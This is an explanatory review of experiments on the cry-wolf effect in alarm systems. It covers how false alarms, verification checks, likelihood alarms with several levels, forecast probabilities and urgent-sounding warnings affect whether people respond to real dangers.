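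The time each response takes should have pushed students the other way. A student who ignores a red light spends no time on it, so checking adds the full eight seconds. Complying already takes a few seconds of clicking, so checking adds less time.

The number of alarms may explain part of the difference. Students with a PPV of 0.9 had about 73 red lights in a block, and those with a PPV of 0.1 had 42. At eight seconds each, checking every red light would have taken nearly 10 minutes in the first group and under six in the second. Students with many red lights therefore had more reason to save time, whatever they felt about the two kinds of error.

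Manzey and colleagues offer two other explanations. Students had been told they were running a chemical plant, so they may have thought a missed fault worse than the scoring implied. Or people may forgive themselves more easily for a mistake made by following a system's advice than for one made by ignoring it. The researchers compare this to action bias, a preference for acting over doing nothing, which an earlier study described in football goalkeepers facing penalty kicks.

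To separate the two explanations, Günzler and Manzey made the task less risky and called the alarm an "assistant system" in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems* (2013). The system's cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the other. The asymmetry was almost exactly the same as before, with the 10% group putting a lot of effort into checking the cues and the 90% group not doing so. The asymmetry can therefore occur without a dangerous setting, and Günzler and Manzey interpret it as a general bias towards following automated advice.

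Wiczorek and Meyer's search task suggests a different explanation: people dislike missing things. Students in the task could give up two points for a second look. An error scored 20 points less than a right answer, so a second look was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of error by more than 10 percentage points. Even when the aid was equally reliable in both directions, students looked again more often after it indicated that there was no target. A general preference for following advice would not produce this difference, because "no target" is advice too.

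With the two aids that were not prone to false alarms, students looked again about as often when they believed they were sorting harmless tissue as when they believed they were screening for cancer. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students who were told the tissue was harmless may still have felt they were searching for something, because some pictures contained the digit 3 and others did not.

The two experiments are compatible if people dislike missing things even when little is at stake. Günzler and Manzey's participants were still monitoring a process, and wrongly ignoring a cue would have been a miss.

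### When the data are in view but people do not search them

A Berlin student who opened the picture of a container could hardly miss the answer. In other jobs, people have to search the raw data, and an alarm influences where they look.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. They tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed data from 99 of them. The screeners had 15 seconds to inspect each of 534 X-ray images of cabin bags and decide whether the bag contained a bomb, a gun or a knife. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything that looked like a bomb. It found 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 frames around harmless material, which gives a PPV of 0.6.

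The three groups of screeners differed only in where the 32 wrong frames appeared. In the first group, all 32 were on bags with nothing forbidden inside. In the second, all were on bags that had a gun or a knife somewhere outside the frame, an error called a miscue. In the third, the wrong frames were split evenly between the two kinds of bag. All the screeners knew that a frame could be wrong and that a weapon might be elsewhere in the bag.

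Screeners who had miscues detected knives less often, by about eight percentage points. Huegli and colleagues found no such loss for bombs, which all three groups detected at least 90% of the time. Detection of guns, which are easier to recognise, fell less than detection of knives, and only the group with both kinds of wrong frame found significantly fewer guns.

The screeners rejected most of the wrong frames, and did so most often in the group that had only miscues, so they were not simply believing the detector. They also did not decide faster when they had miscues. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners may stop searching after they have dealt with the frame, as people do in other search tasks once they have found one target. A screener can therefore correctly reject a false alarm and still miss a knife beside it.

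A misplaced frame may lower detection in its own bag by more than eight points. In the group with only miscues, half of the 32 knives had a misplaced frame nearby, so if the extra misses were all in those bags, detection there fell by about 16 points. In the mixed group, only eight of the knives had one, yet detection fell by a similar amount overall, which by the same calculation would imply a fall of about 30 points in those bags. Frames that are sometimes false and sometimes misplaced may be especially confusing, as Huegli and colleagues propose. But this group also found fewer guns, and its members may have been somewhat weaker screeners to begin with.

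For these reasons, Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners send every bag with a frame to a second search, where staff test it for explosives or open it. Screeners would still inspect the image for other weapons, but they would no longer decide whether the frame was right. For alarms that nobody can check, Manzey and colleagues similarly advise giving operators a fixed instruction to respond if a miss would be very serious. Airline pilots have such an instruction for when their collision-avoidance system tells them to climb or descend.

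People can also check too little because an automated aid is usually right. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews earlier experiments in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system. An aid diagnosed the system's faults, and participants could verify a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in another. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed, and incomplete checking was more common among people who had never seen the aid fail during training.

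Some people who opened every reading still followed wrong advice. The three researchers concluded from their own experiments that people do this for three reasons: they check only part of the information, they see a contradictory reading but discount it, or they look at the reading without taking it in. A log of which readings a person opened can show only the first.

The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two kinds of automation bias. The "weak" kind is following a system without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach, and the "strong" kind is following it despite being aware of that evidence. The article associates the weak kind with negligence. Someone who looks at a reading without taking it in fits neither description well, because they consulted the evidence but did not become aware of it.

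### How good a check has to be

The Berlin results show that a check can remove most of the cry-wolf effect if it is quick (up to about 14 seconds), conclusive and made when the operator is only moderately busy. Walking to a tank to inspect it takes far more time and effort, so these experiments are a poor guide to what a technician would do in that situation. They also did not test PPVs below 0.1, where an operator would have to check many more false alarms to find each true one.

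The check always gave the right answer, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people will use it in the same way. A less accurate check can be useless or valuable, depending on how harmful a miss is. Suppose the check is wrong one time in ten, whether or not the danger is real. If the PPV is 0.1 and misses and unnecessary responses are equally harmful, an operator who relied on the check would be wrong as often as one who ignored every alarm, and would also spend time checking.

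If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless response, the same check is well worth making. The average loss per alarm, counting a needless response as 1, is about 0.3 with the check (leaving out the time it takes), 0.9 for answering every alarm and 2 for ignoring them all. The check still misses one true alarm in ten, so an operator who comes to treat it as conclusive will not look further for those dangers.

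## Do alarms that state how likely the danger is work better?

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal whether a reading has barely passed the threshold or gone far beyond it. A likelihood alarm gives different signals for these cases, so people can tell which warnings are probably true. In most experiments it has cut the number of needless responses. It has done much less to stop people missing real dangers, and in one experiment an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold worked better than any alarm with extra levels.

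### One detector, two thresholds

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that show how likely the danger is in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). In the simplest version, the detector stays the same and the designer adds a second threshold above the existing one. The alarm then has three levels: green for readings below both thresholds, amber for readings between them and red for readings above both. Higher readings are more likely to come from real dangers, so the red light has a higher PPV than the amber light.

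Suppose an ordinary alarm goes off 100 times with a PPV of 0.3, so 30 of the alarms signal real dangers. A second threshold might divide these 100 into 20 red alarms with a PPV of 0.9 and 80 amber warnings with a PPV of 0.15. Of the 30 real dangers, 18 would then come with a red alarm and 12 with an amber warning.

| Policy | Responses | Dangers dealt with | Needless responses | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
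| Answer everything | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Match the ordinary alarm's PPV | 30 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| Answer only red lights | 20 | 18 | 2 | 12 |

Someone who answers only the red lights deals with twice as many dangers as someone who matches, and does a third less work. But they miss the 12 dangers with amber lights, 40% of the total. Those dangers gave weak readings but can still be serious, because a large gas leak far from the sensor can give the same reading as a small one beside it.

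By the cost rule, ignoring the amber lights is right only if a miss is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a needless response. For many serious dangers, a miss is far worse than that, so the best policy is still to answer all 100 alarms. The levels then help only by showing which alarms to answer first.

The original experiment was too small to settle much. It had only four participants, as Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) note in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the likelihood alarm improved people's responses when their tracking task was difficult but had no effect on the tracking itself.

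### Three levels instead of two

Bustamante and Bliss gave their 30 students a second session in which the engine alarm had three levels. Of the same 100 warnings, 16 were now red, 14 of them true, and 84 were yellow, four of them true. With the ordinary alarm, the students had answered 56% of true warnings and 54% of false ones. With three levels, they answered 80% of true warnings and 27% of false ones. The response rate to true warnings rose more when the students' other tasks were harder.

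These averages imply that the students investigated about 96% of red warnings and 25% of yellow ones. Under the experiment's scoring, the best policy was to investigate the red warnings and ignore the yellow ones, so the students still investigated too many yellow warnings. That policy would have earned 1.10 points per warning, compared with at most 0.54 with the ordinary alarm. The red warnings also had a higher-pitched tone, so some of the effect may come from their sounding more urgent.

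More alarm levels should help less when nearly every alarm is true, because people already answer nearly all of them. Clark and Bustamante (2008) tested 40 students on a similar flight task in *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays*. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 means answering true and false alarms equally often. When the alarm was 10% reliable, a likelihood version raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.77. When it was 90% reliable, accuracy was 0.50 with either version, because practically everyone answered every alarm.

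Wiczorek and Manzey tested 60 people in the simulated chemical plant. Out of 100 containers, 68 set off an alert. Half of the participants saw the same red light for every alert, with a PPV of 0.43. The others saw 16 red lights with a PPV of 0.88 and 52 amber ones with a PPV of 0.29. Half of each group could check a container by opening a picture and counting the green marks (15 for a good container, 16 for a faulty one).

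| | Ordinary alarm | Three levels: red | Three levels: amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check possible: repaired | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Check possible: repaired without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Check possible: checked | 92% | 37% | 92% |

Among those who could not check, people with the three-level alarm made fewer wrong decisions. Wiczorek and Manzey believed that this group both missed fewer faults and made fewer needless repairs, but the response rates suggest that only the needless repairs fell. Since nobody could tell a true light from a false one of the same colour, users of the ordinary alarm must have repaired about 20 of the 29 faulty containers it had flagged, along with about 27 good ones. Users of the three-level alarm must have repaired about 19 faulty containers and 13 good ones. They now showed the cry-wolf effect with the amber lights, which covered half of the faults.

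When people could check, both groups made few mistakes. The extra level no longer improved their decisions, but people who had it checked less often. The rates in the table work out to about 63 checks per 100 containers for users of the ordinary alarm and about 54 for users of the three-level alarm.

People with the three-level likelihood alarm also sent more chemical orders. Wiczorek and Manzey report that being able to check reduced orders with the ordinary alarm but not with the likelihood alarm. But their statistical test found no sign of such a difference, so the safer reading is that the extra level helped the main task whether or not people could check.

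Participants trusted the three-level alarm more than the ordinary one, perhaps because an amber light meant only "possibly too high" and so seemed less like a mistake than a red light when the container turned out to be fine. But among participants who could check the alarms, trust in the three-level alarm fell during the session while trust in the ordinary alarm rose. They mostly checked amber lights, about seven in ten of which were false.

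*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, reports two studies that combined likelihood alarms with checks. Changing the proportions of the different alerts made no difference to performance. The likelihood alarm also had no advantage over an ordinary one when checking took more effort, although one would expect levels to be most useful then, because they tell people where to direct it. The alarm may have had no advantage because people skip checks mainly on red lights, which are few. In the experiment above, someone who checked every amber light and no red ones would still have made 52 of a possible 68 checks.

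### Do people use a fourth level?

A designer can divide the amber warnings again. In their 2014 comparison, Wiczorek and colleagues split the 52 amber warnings into 18 amber ones with a PPV of 0.5 and 34 yellow ones with a PPV of 0.18, and left the red level unchanged. Forty-four students worked in the chemical plant without any means of checking.

Students with the ordinary alarm answered 38 of 68 red lights. Those with three levels answered all 16 red lights and 12 of the 52 amber ones. Those with four levels answered all 16 red lights, 12 of the 18 amber ones and one of the 34 yellow ones. Students with four levels made the fewest wrong decisions, and those with the ordinary alarm made the most. Again the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not differ significantly.

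Alarms with five levels seem to work no better than alarms with four. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared alarms with three, four and five levels in an experiment with 48 people. Those with four or five levels made more correct decisions than those with three, but there was no significant difference between four and five. So few people used each alarm that the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

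The students with four levels had treated the yellow light much like the green one. This was reasonable, because containers with the yellow "warning" were safer than average. Fewer than two in ten of them were faulty, compared with three in ten of all containers. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that the students had reduced the four levels to two, and that an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold would have worked just as well.

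*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this with 60 students, again without a check. It used the same three alarms and added an ordinary one that showed red only for readings that the four-level alarm would have shown as amber or red. The new alarm's PPV was 0.69.

People partly merged the levels. Of the 14 students with four levels, 10 ignored nearly all the yellow lights. Half the students answered nearly all the amber lights, as they did the red ones, while the other half treated amber as an intermediate level.

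Students did better with the higher-threshold alarm than with any other. They all made exactly the same number of each type of error as one another, evidently because they obeyed both lights every time. Zirk and colleagues had not expected students using this alarm to miss the fewest faults, since the alarm itself missed the most.

The table shows estimated results for 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The first three rows use the average responses from the 2014 comparison, whose alarms had the same PPVs. The last row assumes that operators always obey the alarm.

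| Alarm | Faults missed by the alarm itself | Faults not repaired in the end | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low threshold | 1 | 14 | 22 |
| Three levels | 1 | 13 | 11 |
| Four levels | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary, higher threshold | 7 | 7 | 11 |

A person who cannot check whether an alarm is true can at best match the detector's sensitivity, by obeying the alarm. Students obeyed the alarm with the higher threshold because most of its red lights were true. Answering only 56% of the low-threshold alarm's red lights reduces the combined sensitivity of person and detector from a d′ of 1.7 to about 0.6.

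The results also favoured that alarm because the scoring counted both errors equally, and Zirk and colleagues had set the alarm's threshold about where a container was as likely to be faulty as not. If a miss were 20 times as bad as the other error, the low-threshold alarm would be the best of the four, provided people responded to all of its red lights. But given how the students actually responded, it would still cause about twice the loss of the alarm with the higher threshold.

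Raising the threshold is seldom an option when dangers are rare. With the same detector and a base rate of 5%, an alarm would have to miss more than 80% of dangers to reach a PPV of 0.69, and few designers would want to be responsible for such an alarm. Zirk and colleagues recommend four levels as a compromise that keeps the low threshold while people respond well to the upper levels. But if operators ignore the yellow light, they will still miss the dangers it signals, and the low threshold will mainly protect the designer from blame.

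### Why the student pilots gained nothing

In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, each pilot did half of the work with a three-level alert. Its middle level, an amber border or the words "traffic traffic", meant that another aircraft would pass three or four miles away, close to the three-mile limit that defined a conflict. The three-level alert did not generally help pilots detect conflicts or keep up their tracking in either experiment.

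In the experiment with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, the three-level alert made responses faster when tracking was easy and slower when it was hard, and tracking was about 7% worse overall. When the threshold was lower and tracking was hard, pilots detected conflicts less accurately with three levels than with two. Colcombe likewise found in four experiments that likelihood alerts did not offset the harm a lower threshold did to other tasks.

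Wiczorek and Manzey object that the pilots' alert displayed distance and so was not really a likelihood alarm. But distance and likelihood went together here, and the counts of conflicts point to a simpler explanation, which is that the extra level hardly changed the PPV of a red border. In the first experiment, the PPV was 0.78 for the ordinary alert and 0.81 for the top level of the three-level alert. In the second, the values were 0.72 and 0.71. In the chemical plant, by contrast, the extra level had raised the PPV of a red light from 0.43 to 0.88.

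The middle-level alarm was correct about half the time, but about half of all aircraft in the task were on course for a conflict anyway. Pilots therefore learned little from an amber border except that the case was difficult, and they still had to study the traffic display to decide. Interpreting one more signal may have burdened them when tracking was already hard. A likelihood alarm can help only if its levels differ enough in PPV to justify different responses.

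### Stated probabilities in weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can give the probability itself. In several laboratory tasks in LeClerc's (2014) dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, non-experts made better decisions when forecasts included the uncertainty, although some ways of expressing it worked better than others.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared the effects of stating probabilities and reducing false alarms. In the experiment, people used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if it froze. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance or decisions, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both.

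That comparison was somewhat uneven because the false-alarm rates were close together. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* gives the counts for two of the groups among the 354 participants. In one group, 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false (a PPV of 0.32), and in the other, 29 of 45 were false (a PPV of 0.36). The group with more false alarms followed the advice less often, but a difference of four percentage points was unlikely to matter as much as giving a probability for each night.

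*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger experiment that varied the history of false alarms much more. In it, 2,000 people in Britain played ten "seasons" online. Each season they had 500 points, which they would lose if the weather turned extreme, and they named the most they would pay for full protection. A forecast gave the probability of extreme weather and included a warning if that probability was 60% or more.

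For nine seasons, a third of the participants got accurate forecasts, a third got too many warnings and a third got too few. About 58% of warnings were false in the group that got too many, compared with about 25% in the group with accurate forecasts. In the tenth season everyone's forecast was accurate, though participants did not know this.

After a warning in that season, people who had seen accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, and those who had seen many false alarms offered 305. This cry-wolf effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations. False alarms from the first three seasons reduced offers about as much as recent ones did. The stated probability had larger effects, up to about 1.1 standard deviations, and people raised their offers with it just as steeply after many false alarms as after few.

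After a warning, people who had experienced many missed alarms offered 349 points, more than the others did, and paid less attention to how high the probability was. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues suggest that these people had concluded that the forecasts always understated the risk.

In both experiments, the forecasts gave probabilities as numbers, and participants had no other task. Operators with a demanding main task see a coloured light and have a few seconds to respond, so the effects may not be the same size for them.

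### Ignored warnings and wrong probabilities

People may stop responding to the lowest level of a likelihood alarm altogether. In the chemical plant, about six of every 30 faulty containers came with a yellow light, and students whose alarm had four levels repaired almost none of them. But when students could check quickly, they checked 92% of the amber lights on the three-level alarm. A low level is therefore most useful where somebody can check it quickly. Otherwise, the designer has to decide in advance whether people should respond to it.

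The stated likelihoods also have to be accurate, because people keep believing inaccurate ones for some time. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave too many warnings by overstating the risk. In the group with many false alarms, the true risk was always 35% when the forecast was 80%, and 40% when it was 85%. Averaged over all the warnings this group could get, the true risk was about 44%, compared with 73% for accurate warnings. A risk-neutral person who knew this would have valued protection after a warning at about 145 points less. After nine seasons, participants had lowered their offers for it by only 25 points.

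A change in the base rate can also make the stated probabilities wrong. The red light that was 88% reliable in the chemical plant would be about 46% reliable if 5% of containers were faulty instead of 30%. A manufacturer who prints "88% likely" on the panel must know how common the danger is where the customer will use the alarm, and somebody has to correct the figure when the base rate changes.

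## Can a more urgent signal restore the response?

A designer who can't reduce the number of false alarms can still make the signal louder, faster or redder. In short experiments, people often respond a little faster to signals that seem urgent, but nobody appears to have measured whether this effect lasts through weeks of false alarms.

### What makes a sound seem urgent

Perceived urgency is how pressing a signal seems to the person who hears or sees it, regardless of the event that triggered it. Many modern warning sounds are built from pulses that last between 100 and 300 milliseconds. Several pulses make up a burst of one or two seconds, and bursts separated by silence make up the complete warning. This structure makes perceived urgency easy to study, because researchers can change one property of a pulse or burst and ask listeners whether it now seems more urgent.

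Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991), in *Improving auditory warning design*, found in this way that a pulse's pitch, mix of overtones and pattern of swelling and fading had clear effects on how urgent it seemed, as did the speed, rhythm, pitch range and melody of a burst. Faster sounds, higher sounds and sounds with irregular overtones seemed more urgent. A syncopated rhythm seemed slightly less urgent than a regular one. The researchers then designed 13 new warnings, and listeners' urgency rankings were close to those predicted. Wiese and Lee (2004), in *Auditory alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, cite research in which louder sounds seemed more urgent and more annoying.

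To find out how much each property matters, Hellier and Edworthy asked 12 psychology students to judge bursts of sound in two ways (*Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, 1989). The students first heard the bursts in threes and picked the most urgent and the next most urgent, until they had compared every burst with every other. They then rated each burst from 0 to 100, where 100 was the most urgent sound imaginable. The rankings and ratings agreed closely, with average correlations between 0.79 and 0.94.

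The ratings fitted Stevens's power law, which relates the physical size of a stimulus to how strong it seems:

U = k × Oᵐ

Here U is the perceived urgency, O is the amount of the property (such as the number of pulses in a given time) and k depends on the units. The exponent m determines how steeply urgency rises with the property. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents that Hellier and Edworthy found.

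| Property | Exponent | Effect of doubling the property | Increase needed to double the urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of repetitions | 0.69 | 61% more urgent | 2.7 times |
| Speed | 0.61 | 53% more urgent | 3.1 times |
| Length | 0.49 | 40% more urgent | 4.1 times |

An engineer would have to stretch a 0.7-second burst to nearly three seconds to double its urgency through length alone. Starting the pulses about 210 milliseconds apart instead of 650 would have the same effect without lengthening the burst. Speeding up the pulses is therefore better when the listener has only a few seconds to act.

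The higher exponent for repetitions is odd, because the bursts in the repetition experiment had the same numbers of pulses and the same lengths as those in the length experiment. But the pulses in the repetition experiment alternated between two pitches, while those in the length experiment stayed at one, so an audible pattern may matter more than the number of sounds.

The exponents also depend on how researchers collect the ratings. A scale that stops at 100 may force listeners to give the most urgent sounds similar ratings. Hellier (1991), in *An Investigation into the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, compared several methods and recommended either letting listeners choose their own range of numbers or having them match urgency to something else they can perceive, such as line length.

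In a second paper, *Improving auditory warning design*, Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993) fitted power functions to speed, pitch, repetition and inharmonicity (overtones that do not fit the main note). For three of these properties, they worked out how large a change produced an equal step in urgency. They combined the steps in new sounds and again predicted the ranking well. Some properties still contributed more than others, even though the steps were supposed to be equal. Speed was the most effective of the four. In *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings*, Hellier and Edworthy (1999) found that pitch has to change more than speed to have the same effect.

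### Do people respond faster to urgent sounds?

People can find one sound much more urgent than another and still respond to it hardly any faster. In *Evaluating Warning Sound Urgency With Reaction Times* (Suied, Susini and McAdams, 2008), 13 people pressed a key as soon as they heard a burst of short pulses. The pulses started either 100 or 300 milliseconds apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the urgency of the fast burst at 0.7 and the slow one at 0.2, but they responded to the fast one only 10 milliseconds sooner. Tracking a target on a screen at the same time slowed their responses by about 100 milliseconds.

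Suied and colleagues argue that the benefit could be larger in a real emergency. When they left out unusually slow and fast responses, the fast burst shortened response times by 15 milliseconds while people were tracking and by six while they were only watching. They repeated the experiment with both bursts equally loud and got similar results.

They also report that earlier experiments disagreed about whether more urgent sounds get faster responses. Burt and colleagues (1995) found that differences in urgency made no significant difference to response times. Haas and Casali (1995) found that people responded faster to louder pulses, but not when the gap between pulses was shorter. Each pulse lasted 350 milliseconds and people took about 450 milliseconds to respond, so most had probably begun to react before they could hear how long the gap was. *The Relationship between Task Performance,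 Reaction Time, and Perceived Urgency* (Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues, 2000) reports faster responses to the most urgent warnings in two experiments.

In the experiment by Suied and colleagues, every sound required a response, so nobody had to decide whether to believe it. Wiese and Lee tested conditions closer to those that produce the cry-wolf effect. Sixteen people drove a simulator with a collision warning that was false half the time, and occasionally handled e-mail by voice. One version of the warning was a nearly continuous sound, 17 decibels louder than the other. When the car in front really braked, drivers took their foot off the accelerator about 325 milliseconds sooner with the louder version. They then took about 200 milliseconds longer to move the foot to the brake, so they began braking only about 130 milliseconds sooner. Wiese and Lee interpret this as a calmer, more controlled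 response.

Even this gain of 325 milliseconds may not be reliable. Drivers also released the accelerator 350 milliseconds sooner when the e-mail alert was the more urgent one. That difference was largest, at more than 850 milliseconds, when no e-mail alert sounded near the collision warning, which Wiese and Lee found difficult to explain. Because the alert's sound seemed to matter even when it wasn't playing, chance or some unknown factor may also have contributed to the 325 milliseconds. In a second experiment, with 16 other drivers, neither how densely sound filled each burst of the warning nor how long the warning lasted changed how soon they released the accelerator.

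Drivers did not rate the warnings meant to sound more urgent as more urgent in either experiment, although listeners in earlier research had rated the second experiment's dense sound at 61 out of 100 for urgency and its sparse sound at 38. Wiese and Lee suggest that drivers may class every collision warning as urgent. However, drivers in the first experiment rated the louder warning as more annoying (5.3 against 4.4 out of 10) and less appropriate (4.9 against 5.6), and reported a higher workload with it. Annoyance matters for safety because it gives people a reason to switch an alarm off, as anaesthetists have often done before operations.

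### Ranking signals by the hazard

Urgency mapping assigns the most urgent-seeming signals to the situations that most need a quick response. This gives operators information that the PPV does not. By the cost rule, an operator should answer an alarm with a PPV of 0.2 only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a needless response. If the plant reserves its fastest sound for hazards where a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless response, an operator who hears that sound knows the alarm is worth answering even at that PPV.

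An alarm that is less likely to be true can still need a more urgent signal. Suppose a gas alarm has a PPV of 0.05, and a missed leak is 100 times as bad as a needless response. A blocked-filter alarm has a PPV of 0.9, but a miss is only twice as bad as a needless response. A likelihood alarm would show red for the filter and a lower level for the gas. But if one needless response counts as 1 unit of harm, ignoring the gas alarm does 5 units of harm on average, and ignoring the filter alarm does 1.8. The gas alarm should therefore sound more urgent, even though it is nearly always false. If both dangers grow worse with time, the designer should also consider how much harm each second of delay would do.

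The most urgent-sounding hospital alarms have not always been the most important. Eleven students who did not know what the sounds meant rated the urgency of 13 operating-room alarms from 1 to 10. The alarms were adjusted to seem equally loud. An overheating alarm on a patient-warming device scored highest, at 8.8, although it seldom goes off and has little immediate clinical importance. The top-priority alarms of two patient monitors scored only 3.6 and 3.1, and the second monitor's medium-priority alarm also scored 3.1. As a group, alarms about the equipment seemed more urgent than alarms about the patient.

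Experienced staff may learn what each sound means, so a poor ranking based on students' judgements does not prove that patients are harmed. The second experiment by Edworthy and colleagues tested directly whether a mismatch impairs performance. People had to do an addition task when they heard a warning, and the urgency of the warning either matched the difficulty of the task or did not. Mismatches made performance worse, but only in some conditions.

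Wiese and Lee found less support for urgency mapping. They expected drivers to report the least workload with an urgent collision warning and a mild e-mail alert, and the most with the reverse, but workload did not differ significantly between the pairings. In the second experiment, drivers who heard a larger difference in urgency between the two sounds reported slightly less workload (a correlation of −0.22), but annoyance was more strongly correlated with workload (0.52). Each drive had only a few alerts of two easily distinguished types, so drivers had little need for the sounds to rank them by urgency. An anaesthetist with a dozen devices might benefit more from urgency mapping.

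A recent redesign shows how hard it is to make alarms both pleasant and easy to rank. In 2024, the University Hospital Zurich introduced new sounds for its Philips patient monitors. The low-priority sounds were softer and more widely spaced, the medium-priority ones had a distinctive pitch and timing, and the high-priority ones were less shrill. In *Anesthesia Providers’ Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System*, Gasciauskaite, Senn and colleagues (2026) asked 90 anaesthesia staff for comments before the change and 77 of them again about four months after it.

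After the redesign, positive reactions rose from 27% to 52% of the comments on how staff felt about the sounds. But the share of suggestions asking for clearer differences between alarms also rose, from 10% to 32%. Some staff said they often missed the new sounds when work was hectic. Gasciauskaite and colleagues conclude that the redesign did not make priorities easier to recognise. They collected opinions but did not time responses, so the complaints do not show that staff reacted more slowly.

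### Voices, words and colours

A spoken alarm can name the problem as well as sound urgent. In *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, Weedon, Hellier and colleagues had people rate warning words spoken in an urgent, a non-urgent and a monotone style. The style changed how urgent the words seemed, and the researchers used its acoustic properties to build synthetic warnings. In *Effects of Synthesized Voice Warning Parameters on Perceived Urgency*, Park and Jang tested synthetic voices on 10 native and 10 non-native speakers of English. Speaking rate, average pitch, the rise and fall of the pitch and the type of voice all changed perceived urgency. So voices follow some of the same rules as other sounds, but the choice of words adds another way to get the ranking wrong, because the tone can contradict the words, as when a calm voice announces a fire or a frantic one announces a paper jam.

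American safety signs usually pair a word with a colour to show the level of hazard, with "danger" on red, "warning" on orange and "caution" on yellow. Combining cues can help people read a sign, but it makes experiments harder to interpret. The 1993 Florida experiment changed colour and sound together, making it impossible to separate their effects.

### Urgent alarms that are often false

In that experiment, Bliss varied urgency as well as the PPV. Urgency had a statistically significant but modest effect on how often, how quickly and how accurately the students responded.

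If a more urgent sound doesn't help people tell true alarms from false ones, the extra responses it produces are not necessarily an improvement. Suppose it raises the response rate from 25% to 35% at a PPV of 0.25. Out of 100 alarms, people would answer 2.5 more true ones and 7.5 more false ones, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than three times as bad as a needless response.

In *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect*, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) tested two ways to restore lost responses. They compared three groups of 20 students: one received more urgent alarms, one was falsely told to expect fewer false alarms, and one was a control. Later research on tones has shown that more urgent signals can offset some of the damage done by mistrust, at least in the short term.

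The two methods affect different parts of the decision. A claim of fewer false alarms raises a person's estimate of the PPV. An urgent sound may suggest that a miss would be worse, or it may just be harder to overlook. If it is only harder to overlook, it can help an operator who has not noticed the alarm, but an operator who has noticed it and decided that it is probably false has no new reason to act.

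Urgent voices have also improved responses to unreliable alarms. Forty psychology students at Old Dominion University responded to spoken alarms while working on a set of flight-like tasks over four sessions. The alarms differed in reliability, and some of the voices were edited to sound more urgent. The students trusted the more reliable system more, and they reacted more appropriately when the voice sounded urgent.

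An urgent voice doesn't indicate which alarms are true if false alarms sound just as urgent. It could still make reactions more appropriate by getting people to pay closer attention. Or people may just have answered more alarms, which produces more correct decisions when more than half of the alarms are true. Answering more alarms would not help when most are false, so the result may not carry over to rare dangers.

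### How long could the gain last?

Part of any early gain may come simply from changing the sound. An operator who hears a new alarm may reasonably wonder whether somebody has repaired the system, and answer a few alarms to find out. To rule this out, researchers would need a comparison group whose new alarm sounds no more urgent than the old one.

Once operators learn that the urgent sound is true no more often than the old one, they have good reason to ignore it again. They may also start to ignore other alarms that use it. Suppose a plant has 10 red alarms and 90 yellow ones a day, with five true alarms in each group. If the manager worries that operators are ignoring the yellow alarms and makes those red too, the PPV of a red alarm drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The Berlin students who could not check their alarms answered red lights only about a third as often at a PPV of 0.1 as at 0.5. If the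 operators came to behave the same way, they would answer far fewer of the alarms that had been red from the start.

A false claim about reliability fails differently, because people's experience with the alarms contradicts it. Suppose people are told that three in four alarms are true, when only one in four is. After two true alarms and six false ones, the evidence favours the real figure over the claimed one by 81 to 1. Someone who began with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the claim should now put them at about 4 to 1 against. People who believe the claim also discover the error sooner, because they answer more alarms and so find more false ones.

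Real people may take longer to notice the deception, as they did with the exaggerated risks in the British forecasting experiment. But operators who discover it will have less reason to believe the next statement about the alarm, even if it is true. A manager can honestly tell them that only one alarm in 20 is real and that missing it could kill someone. Later false alarms will not contradict this, so operators will still have a reason to respond.

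None of these experiments exposed people to an urgent but unreliable alarm for long. Wiese and Lee's first group drove for 90 minutes on each of two days and heard 16 collision warnings in the main drives, eight of them false. The Zurich study lasted for months but recorded only opinions. No published experiment appears to have kept the PPV constant, raised the urgency and then measured responses for weeks or months.

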